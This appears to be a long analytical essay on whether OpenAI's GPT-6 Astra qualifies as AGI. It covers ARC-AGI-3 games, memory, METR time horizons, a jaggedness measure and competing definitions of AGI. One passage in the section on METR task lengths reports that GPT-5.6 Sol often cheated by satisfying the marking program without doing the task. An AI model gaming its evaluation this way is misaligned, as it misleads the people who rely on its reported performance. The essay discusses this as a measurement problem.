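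So a system's skill at these games can come partly from the model and partly from the software around it. The boundary between the two also changes. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first used as a technique with an existing model and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. Where the skill comes from hardly matters to someone who wants to use the system, as long as the same software works for other tasks. But someone who calls a model generally intelligent because of its score needs to say which software it had.

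Better software explains only part of the progress. Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared in September, came from different harnesses, as The Next Web later explained after making the same comparison itself. But on the Standard harness alone, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. With its memory features on, Sol had reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra solved almost everything on the harder ones.

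### Astra's notes and moves

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. In a game called s5i5, where the player has to change the lengths of coloured parts, it wrote a plan that read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the order matters. In another game, it recorded the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. Nobody had given it this notation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 did something similar in July, turning games into algebra and working out equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and more compact than those of other models.

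When the foundation let Astra write and run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for patrolling guards. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Opus 4.7 had failed to do that in ka59, where it kept its theory about clicking after the theory stopped working.

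A plan for several moves succeeds only if the player can predict what each move will do, so by Chen and colleagues' standard, Astra had a model of these small worlds. It also built that model from very little experience. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It now thinks that once a leading model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

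The median covers only the people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. But those players had little reason to save moves. The foundation paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, so it made sense to press a key to see what it did. Astra could think for any length of time before pressing anything. Its run also cost about $315 a game, compared with about $13 for each game that a person attempted. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that efficiency could also be measured in time, computing power or risk, and that counting only actions was a choice.

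### How new were the games?

In the spring the foundation still held that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was tied to what a model already knew. It cited models' limited ability to handle new domains as a key argument that they fell short of AGI. Astra's results are strong evidence against the general claim that AI systems can't cope with novelty. Astra couldn't have looked up the rules of 55 unpublished games, and it had to work out the goal as well as how to reach it.

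A critic could reply that OpenAI might have trained Astra on similar games. The foundation warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of computer-generated imitations, as it suspects they did with the puzzles, but it gives no evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. It also tried to make every game different from the others. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Critics and defenders of current models both need a measure of similarity like this, fixed before the test.

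Even so, the format was familiar by September, because the public games had been available for five months. Preparing for the format can help a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the foundation's competition that is built on an open model and runs on a single graphics card without internet access. The system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It had no training on the test games, so it learned their rules as it played. But its designers knew that it would face a grid, a few keys and a series of levels, and they had prepared it for that format.

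This success fits what Chollet calls broad generalisation, since the games were new but of a familiar kind. To find out whether the model can generalise further, testers would need to give the same model an unfamiliar problem in a format nobody had prepared it for. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Its format is very different, but the game is a sequel, so much of it may have been familiar.

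The games are also simpler than most other unfamiliar situations. Their rules never change and involve no chance. Each level has a fixed goal, and the player knows when they have reached it. A new employee often has to work out what a manager wants, and may not hear for weeks whether they got it right. Marcus expected Astra to do best on tasks where a computer can check the result, as it can in these games. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met the standard expected of an employee in tests on real work at the research group Epoch AI.

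### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, just as efficiently. When it launched the games, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI, and it maintained that position in September. It calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says that the games are too limited to represent the complexity of the real world. Under its definition, a perfect score shows that a system can learn one kind of skill efficiently, but people can learn many others.

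The foundation has always expected to replace its tests as AI improves. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. The foundation thinks the autumn's mathematical proofs drew on the same abilities as the games, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

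Testing invention will make it harder to compare models with people. The foundation has kept only puzzles and games that untrained people could solve, so a model's failure on them counted as a gap between AI and ordinary human intelligence. Most people rarely invent anything important. Unless ARC-AGI-4 asks for small inventions that an untrained adult can manage, a model could fail it and still be as general as most people who take it.

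## Learning after training, long tasks and everyday work

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games, but playing them didn't make it a better player. Its weights stayed the same, and the shorthand it invented for one game was gone by the next, as Huxiu points out. A person who played such games for a week would keep some habits and hunches for the next week. In New Delhi, Hassabis listed this gap first among the weaknesses of current AI. According to NDTV, he said most models are effectively frozen after training, so they can't learn from new experience as it happens or adapt fully to one user's circumstances. He also said they can't yet form coherent strategies that span years.

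### Where a model can keep what it learns

Suppose a client tells an AI translator to call a certain machine part a "bracket", never a "clamp". The quickest way for the model to learn this is in context, which means using the instruction without any change to its weights. But it loses the instruction when the conversation ends or outgrows the context window, the most text the model can process at once.

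Models now use long context windows much more reliably. In one test from OpenAI's launch tables, the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens (word fragments), the length of several novels, Astra scored 96.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. Finding a passage in that much text is useful, but it is far from learning a trade.

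The model can also write "bracket, never clamp" in a file, which the harness adds to its input next time. When its context window filled up, OpenAI's Codex used to rely only on compaction, which summarises earlier work, and each summary could drop details such as why an earlier repair had failed. With Astra, Codex can keep notes from one window to the next. Astra can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced this feature experimentally in September and planned to make it the default within weeks.

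Finally, the developer can train the model further on the client's documents. This changes the weights, so the model no longer needs a reminder. Companies retrain their models often, but they choose the training data, which normally doesn't include what one client said. Retraining for each client would cost far more than saving a note. It can also make a network worse at things it could already do, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A note is also easier to correct, because the client can read it, while nobody can easily find one preference among billions of weights.

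For facts and simple rules, notes are a good substitute for lasting memory and in some ways work better. They work less well for skills. A lawyer who has read thousands of contracts may notice that a clause is odd before she can say why, and she couldn't pass that ability on to a successor in writing. Notes also help only if the model guesses correctly what will matter later. ARC Prize found that Astra did much worse on the ARC games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, which suggests that this is a limit even within one short task.

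An insurer could test Brockman's view that it hardly matters whether memory is stored in the weights or in a scratchpad. It could give a model 40 similar claims to process, first with notes and then without, and give the same claims to a new employee. If the model with notes improved as much as the employee between the first ten claims and the last ten, Brockman would be right about that job.

### One model's spread of scores

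The AGI Society listed several of Astra's results together, which range from nearly perfect to below 50%. The table below shows them in percent, with the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and of the best Claude model in OpenAI's tables added.

| Test | What the model must do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
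| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out long professional jobs on a computer | 59.3 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 57.2 | – | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | Complete office processes with many steps | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |

The designers of each test decided how hard to make it, so these scores don't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office work. Choosing easier processes could have turned the 41% into 80%. The tests also use different marking schemes. The OSWorld figure covers only the tasks that work without internet access and includes partial credit, so a model could score 70% by getting most of the way through every task without finishing any.

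Astra's weak spots depend on whether one looks at its raw scores or compares it with its rivals. Its lowest score is on AutomationBench, where it beats the best Claude model by 10 points. It scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam but trails Claude Fable 5.1 there by almost 8 points. MindStudio, a software vendor, takes the AutomationBench result as a sign that Astra is far better than Sol at chaining steps together. But one would need to know how an office worker does on the same processes to judge whether Astra's 41% on AutomationBench is poor.

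### How long a task can a model finish?

The research group METR measures tasks of different kinds by how long each would take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task lengths at which it crosses 50% and 80%.

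A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizons Huxiu gives for Astra, 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, are those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The last update listed on METR's page is from May, four months before Astra came out. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the following figures from METR's data file on 6 October, lists nothing for Astra.

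| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 looks almost twice as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% success, but Gemini is ahead at 80%. The margins of error are wide, so neither lead is certain. Still, someone choosing between them should decide how often they can accept failure. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, suggests that the higher rate matters when a mistake would be serious or hard for the user to spot. A programmer who can test the result may be happy with 50%.

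Stricter requirements shrink the horizon very quickly. The two published points for Opus 4.6 fit the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 12)^0.595)

where t is the human time in hours. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about 18 minutes at 90% success and 5 minutes at 95%. At 99% it would be 19 seconds, which shows why METR doesn't publish that figure. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the answer completely.

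A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which the model solves every time and others never. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR employee Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but Cotra counted only four that it solved reliably. Users who learn which tasks a model solves reliably can get much more out of it than its average suggests.

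In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR published new measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as it was for earlier models, Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly 4 to 10 hours, well above 70 minutes.

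### How solid the task lengths are

METR warned in May that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours because only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. It added longer tasks in November. METR also estimated most of the human completion times for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more had times measured from people completing them.

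Cheating is a further problem, because a model may satisfy the program that marks its work without doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures a sound measurement.

Even with perfect data, a tenfold increase in the time horizon wouldn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

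### People fail long tasks too

METR's human testers sometimes failed too, so a 50% success rate is less poor than it sounds for an employee. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, reports that they gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, even though METR paid them extra for speed or success. METR calculates human task times from successful attempts only.

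If three of five testers finish a task in 4, 5 and 6 hours and the other two are still working at the eight-hour limit, METR would record the task as taking about 4.9 hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times. But only 60% of the testers succeeded, so a model that solves the task half the time is nearly as reliable as they were. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' time horizons by 28 to 47% but hardly change the rate at which they double.

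People also fail differently from models. Someone who gives up at least lets the employer know that the job isn't done. The review points out that models in the original study failed only by submitting wrong answers, which an employer may not discover until later. In ordinary work, people can also ask a colleague or take another day. Comparing success rates under test conditions therefore probably flatters the models.

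### Plans, and work without a marking scheme

Long jobs are hard partly because mistakes add up. If each step goes right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a 20-step job will succeed only 36% of the time, as Metavert notes. An agent can do better if it catches its mistakes, and worse if it starts from a wrong assumption.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI asked Astra and its predecessor to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked silently for 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who had early access, said Astra had worked on a single job for days. He also had it build a walk-through version of the Library of Alexandria with readable scrolls and competing accounts of the library's destruction.

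Mistakes matter more in running a business. Huxiu also mentions a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without considering the consequences and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers, so the loss alone shows little, but an ordinary manager would know that the rent was due. Astra is only three months old, so nobody can have seen it carry out a strategy that spans years.

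METR's November tests included work that a computer can't mark. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Similarly, Hong found in tests at Epoch AI that none of six models met the standard for employees.

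Two AI companies' data on their own staff's tasks also show a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. At these ratios, a model with an implied horizon of a full working day would manage only about a quarter of an hour of real work.

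Some of that difference comes from the method. Naam estimated METR's figures for these models from Epoch's general index of AI capability instead of using METR's own measurements. METR's human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it. If a task takes a newcomer two hours and an experienced employee 30 minutes, that alone accounts for a factor of four. However, explaining a factor of 33 would take several such corrections, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Models' skill at well-defined software tasks seems to carry over only partly to office work.

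### Measuring unevenness itself

None of these tests measures how uneven a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do so. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and Meredith Ringel Morris also led the work on "Levels of AGI". A tester first chooses a list of cognitive abilities, of practical skills such as coding, or of the tasks people actually use AI for. For each item, the tester calculates

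z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, so a z of 2 means the model is as far above average as a person in roughly the top 2%. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't outweigh all the others. The z-scores form the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J. A model with the same z for every skill has a J of 0, whether it is above or below the human average.

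The paper illustrates this with two models and two tests, a mathematics competition called AIME and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Model | z in mathematics | z in visual puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini became less uneven because it improved more at its weaker subject. Two tests are far too few to judge either model, and Morris and colleagues present them only as an example.

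Individuals aren't perfectly even by this measure, although the average of many people is. If people's scores on the two tests followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and fewer than 0.3% would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would make sense to publish the spread of J among people beside a model's J, so that readers could see whether the model is unusually uneven.

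J can also fall because the tests have too few hard questions. On the paper's figures, full marks would give a z of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model with perfect scores would have a J of 0.47 however uneven it was on harder problems. Capping z has a similar effect. A model with z-scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 has a J of 1.58. If all four scores rose by 3 before the cap was applied, J would drop to 0.83, although the differences between the model's abilities hadn't changed.

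### Shrinking or moving?

Whether Astra's performance is less uneven than Sol's depends on the scale. The gap between FrontierMath and AutomationBench scores was 65 percentage points for Sol and is 56 for Astra, which suggests that unevenness has shrunk. Measured in successes per failure, however, the gap has more than doubled. Sol had about 4.9 successes per failure in mathematics and 0.22 in office automation, a ratio of 22, while Astra has about 41 and 0.71, a ratio of 58. Percentage points suit someone who wants to know how many jobs will get done, and successes per failure suit someone who has to deal with the failures.

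Morris and colleagues expect uneven performance to last, though they accept that it could be temporary and that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. They also suggest that reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check may make models more uneven. This fits the pattern of late 2026. Models have largely caught up on puzzles they did badly on a year or two ago and are far better than most people at mathematics, but they are improving more slowly at work that needs judgement. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. On this evidence, the weak spots are becoming less severe, and the largest gap is now in work that is hard to assess.

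Firmer evidence on whether unevenness is shrinking would require two sets of tasks. The first would stay the same from year to year and include some tasks too hard for any current model. It would have human results for every task and use human judges where automatic checks are impossible. The second would be a new random sample, drawn for each test, of what people had done at work that month. If successive models performed more evenly on both sets, unevenness would really be shrinking. If they improved in this way only on the fixed set, developers would have repaired the known weaknesses while new ones appeared elsewhere.

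## How informal criteria and formal definitions judge the same system

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over more than 70 years, though it had direct results for only some of the tests. People also judge Astra by standards that didn't start out as research: a remark in an interview, a bet, a sentence in a company's charter and the rules of a forecasting website. People who use different standards can reach different conclusions about Astra even when they accept the same test scores.

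### A theory, an adversary and a bet

In an interview in January 2025, Hassabis said he had always wanted to see whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. He asked whether AI, which can play Go at world-champion level, could have invented the game, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

Nobody can give that test to Astra, because its training data covered relativity. A laboratory would have to train a new model only on text from before Einstein's papers. If that model failed, critics would blame a lack of creativity, and defenders would point out that far less text survives from before 1905 than exists on the modern internet. The autumn 2026 proofs don't settle the matter, since people had already stated the conjectures. But the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a completely new construction, so proving an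 existing conjecture can take more invention than Hassabis's contrast suggests.

Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, defines AGI as the ability to generalise to "an adversarially chosen new benchmark". *Can AI models reason like a human?*, a blog post that quotes him, adds that no human should have trained the system specifically for that benchmark. The adversary can study the system before choosing, so if a model does well on every published kind of puzzle, the adversary can look for an unpublished kind.

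No system could meet Shear's criterion if it is taken literally, because an adversary who loses can always choose another test. People would fail too, since the adversary could ask them to multiply 12-digit numbers in their heads. One remedy would be to limit the adversary to tests that most adults can manage. Another criterion in the same post has a similar limit, since it requires a system to cope with small changes to a problem only as well as a person can.

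In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, published ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and bet on whether AI would manage eight of them by the end of 2027. They thought four of the tasks suited ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check.

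Brundage still wins the bet if a system fails two tasks. But the system can't fail all three of the book, screenplay and discovery tasks, because that would leave only seven successes. It must therefore do at least one thing that hardly any human can do. Even the "ordinary" list is demanding, since the obituaries have to match those in The New York Times.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would expect to profit only if he were at least 91% sure of winning. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. They agreed that success on eight tasks from their list would be strong evidence that a system is general. They didn't say that seven successes would be evidence against it, so the list is better for confirming generality than for ruling it out.

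### Definitions that somebody had to act on

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but the charter doesn't specify how to count work. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60% of occupations, but those occupations pay only 40% of all wages. The system would qualify as AGI if we count occupations but not if we count wages.

OpenAI's GDPval test comes fairly close to this definition. It covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. But OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced its Astra model (EconoTimes, 2026).

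The term AGI also had legal force in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, where reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. Huxiu describes this clause as insurance for the promise in OpenAI's charter to benefit all humanity. The idea was that investors could profit from the work leading up to AGI, but no company should own AGI itself.

On 27 February 2026, after two attempts to make the clause more precise, the companies announced that the definition and the process hadn't changed. Two months later they published new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads those words as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*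 also interprets them as a reference to the clause, and puts the revenue share at 20%. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives predictability as an advantage of the new agreement, and lawyers can certainly apply a date more easily than a definition of AGI.

The forecasting website Metaculus has to decide what counts as AGI because it scores people's predictions. It asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and separately when the first "general" AI will. For the weaker question, one system must meet four conditions:

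- pass a modest version of the Turing test
- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- do well on the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

The stronger question also has four conditions, according to Longterm Wiki. The system must assemble a model Ferrari or something equivalent, and solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. It must also pass a much harder Turing test. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site, this Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine.

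In February 2026 Ethan Mollick wrote on X that AI had met every condition of the weaker question except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But the question requires a single system to meet all the conditions, and he was counting GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronoun test and GPT-4 for the SAT.

To settle the weaker question, Metaculus (2023) accepts a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses vote on it. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era could hardly count as such a statement, because he didn't mention the conditions. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026.

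### Who chooses the tasks, and what a failure costs

The table compares these standards. The contract is missing because its board and profit triggers didn't test a system on any tasks.

| Standard | Who chooses the tasks | Failures allowed | Mainly judges | Tools and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Hassabis, from the history of science | None | Invention | Only what people knew at the time |
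| Shear | An adversary, after seeing the system | None | Learning | No special training |
| Marcus and Brundage | The two bettors in 2024, but with new films, novels and games | Two out of ten | Performance | Some tailoring, within a cost limit |
| OpenAI's charter | Nobody has chosen any | Almost half of all work | Performance | Not stated |
| Metaculus | The question's author, in advance | None | Performance | One unified system |

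Formal rules aren't always more forgiving than informal ones. A system that proved every theorem it was given but couldn't assemble a model car would fail Metaculus's stronger question, just as it would fail Shear's test if the adversary beat it. Under the charter, though, the same system could fail at all assembly work and still qualify if it did well enough elsewhere.

Fixed thresholds also require some human judgement. Metaculus has its panel of three, and Marcus and Brundage give their judges broad discretion, including over how general the winning systems are. The judges can decide whether a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer, but they can't replace that task with a different one because an AI turned out to be good at it.

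The distinction between performance and learning matters most for the video games. On 21 September Astra won NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game in which death is permanent. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this was the first win by a language model. Astra won on its third attempt, in a game that lasted 37,140 turns. Kenny chose NetHack because a model can explain a monster or an item well and then fail to use that knowledge in play. The win is therefore good evidence that Astra can act on what it can explain, at least in this game.

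Astra's NetHack play is weaker evidence that it can learn a new game, which the bet requires. People have written about NetHack for decades, and Astra could look things up while it played, even in the game's source code. The ARC games, whose rules Astra had to discover for itself, are closer to what Marcus and Brundage asked for, but they are much smaller than most commercial video games.

NetHack also complicates the usual argument about tools. In January, Kenny expected a model to win only with a carefully handmade harness, but Astra built the harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. A person who builds the tools deserves some of the credit for a win, but tools that the model builds are part of what it can do. Banning all tools would exclude this evidence. If tools are allowed, evaluators should still check who made them and what information they contain.

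### Ten verdicts on Astra

The next table applies these standards, along with the Turing test and two definitions from earlier sections, to the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September. "Untested" means nobody has produced the evidence the standard requires.

| Standard | What it asks | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Attempt almost any task that people can put into words | Results in mathematics, programming, games and office work | Met |
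| Turing test | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Results from earlier GPT models | Untested |
| Hassabis | Invent a theory such as relativity from what people knew before | None possible, because it has read about relativity | Untested |
| Shear | Do well on a new test that an adversary chooses | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC's unpublished games, depending on the harness, but in a public format | Untested |
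| Marcus and Brundage | Manage eight of ten varied tasks | Good results on new games and one formalised proof | Untested |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval score, and weak results in office automation | Untested, probably not met |
| Microsoft contract | Satisfy the clause on AGI | The companies removed the clause in April | No longer applies |
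| Metaculus, weakly general | Meet four conditions, including the Atari game | Earlier GPT models met three between them | Untested |
| Metaculus, general | Meet four conditions, including assembling a model car | No demonstration with a robot | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Get full marks for ten mental abilities | Fixed weights, so no long-term memory without outside notes | Not met |

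Astra clearly meets only one standard, which much weaker models had already met, and clearly fails only one. The public evidence is too limited to show whether it meets the other seven that still apply. That is surprising for a model that two of the industry's best-known executives have called AGI. OpenAI could quickly resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing a GDPval score or having Astra play an Atari game.

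The AGI Society is fairly careful here, listing only "prior GPT evidence" for the Turing and Lovelace tests. It warns against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from another model, and the same warning applies to this evidence. A newer model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, but the companies retrain models in ways that change how they talk, so Astra might be worse than GPT-4.5 was at passing for a person.

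The Lovelace test wouldn't be very informative even if somebody gave it to Astra. A machine passes if it makes something that its designers can't explain from its design. This standard made sense for programs that people wrote line by line, but nobody can trace even an ordinary sentence through the weights of a language model, so almost anything Astra wrote might pass.

The verdict on the Marcus–Brundage tasks could change soonest. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten. Astra has since formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, but the task about published proofs requires an AI to formalise proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. Astra's record in larger games is mixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it got further than any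 other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but spent several of those hours farming potatoes after a monster blew up its character.

The judges would also have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but that would be a perverse reason to rule out the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof counts toward the bet only if the judges accept that OpenAI's internal model and Astra are similar enough, because Marcus and Brundage ruled out using ten completely separate systems. For each task, they did allow tailoring that used up to about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

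### Why keep a criterion loose?

A developer can prepare a model for a published test, perhaps without meaning to. Some independent researchers told Live Science (*OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*) that Astra's record scores owed a lot to careful prompt tuning. Prompt tuning can't explain much of Astra's result on the ARC games, because the Standard harness is the same for every company's model. But it's a reasonable worry about tests that OpenAI ran itself. Shear's adversary could switch to a test for which nobody had tuned the prompts.

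A loose criterion can also be closer to what people mean. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that a bad measure is worse than none, and gives the example that judging happiness by how often people smile would make flight attendants the happiest people on earth. Metaculus's stronger question may have the same fault. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the author worries that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself could still meet all four conditions. The few people who bet on this put a 76% chance on the system that meets them not seeming like AGI to the author.

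The drawback is that a critic can adjust a loose criterion so that no system meets it. The criterion in the blog post that quotes Shear is that a system can do whatever a five-year-old can do. Walsh, speaking to Information Age about Astra, chose an eight-year-old instead. These are different people, so neither has changed their criterion, but neither explains their choice of age. Walsh would have made a much better prediction if he had listed a dozen things that eight-year-olds do and said how many Astra would fail.

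In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of switching standards. Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang's post by pointing to the ten tasks in the bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester is right that the tasks are too hard to be requirements for AGI. But Marcus had published them 20 months before Astra came out, so he didn't invent them to exclude it, and Astra also fails the definition he helped write. The mistake is to treat the tasks as requirements, when Marcus and Brundage had called them only strong evidence of AGI.

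Written rules make it possible to settle such a dispute, because anyone can look up what Marcus agreed to and when. But people can still change the rules openly. OpenAI and Microsoft removed their definition of AGI two months after confirming it, which they were entitled to do because nobody else was a party to the contract. A forecasting site can't change its definition as easily, because thousands of people have already made predictions under the old wording.

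A test can fix its rules in advance while leaving the tasks open. Before a company finishes its next model, for example, a panel could announce that it will choose 20 tasks after the release, all in formats it has never used before. It would give each task to 50 ordinary adults and replace any that fewer than 40 could do. The model would pass if it managed 18 of the 20. The developer couldn't train for particular tasks, and the panel couldn't raise the pass mark after seeing the result. People would still argue about which tasks to include, but they would have to do so before they knew the model's score.

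### The same expectations and different dates

For decades, AI researchers could work towards AGI, and plan for it in general terms, without agreeing on exactly where it began. In the same way, someone driving from New York to the Bay Area can head west for days before deciding between San Francisco and San Jose. The vagueness began to matter once Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era and Huang had written that AGI had arrived, because people then needed to know what each of them meant by the term.

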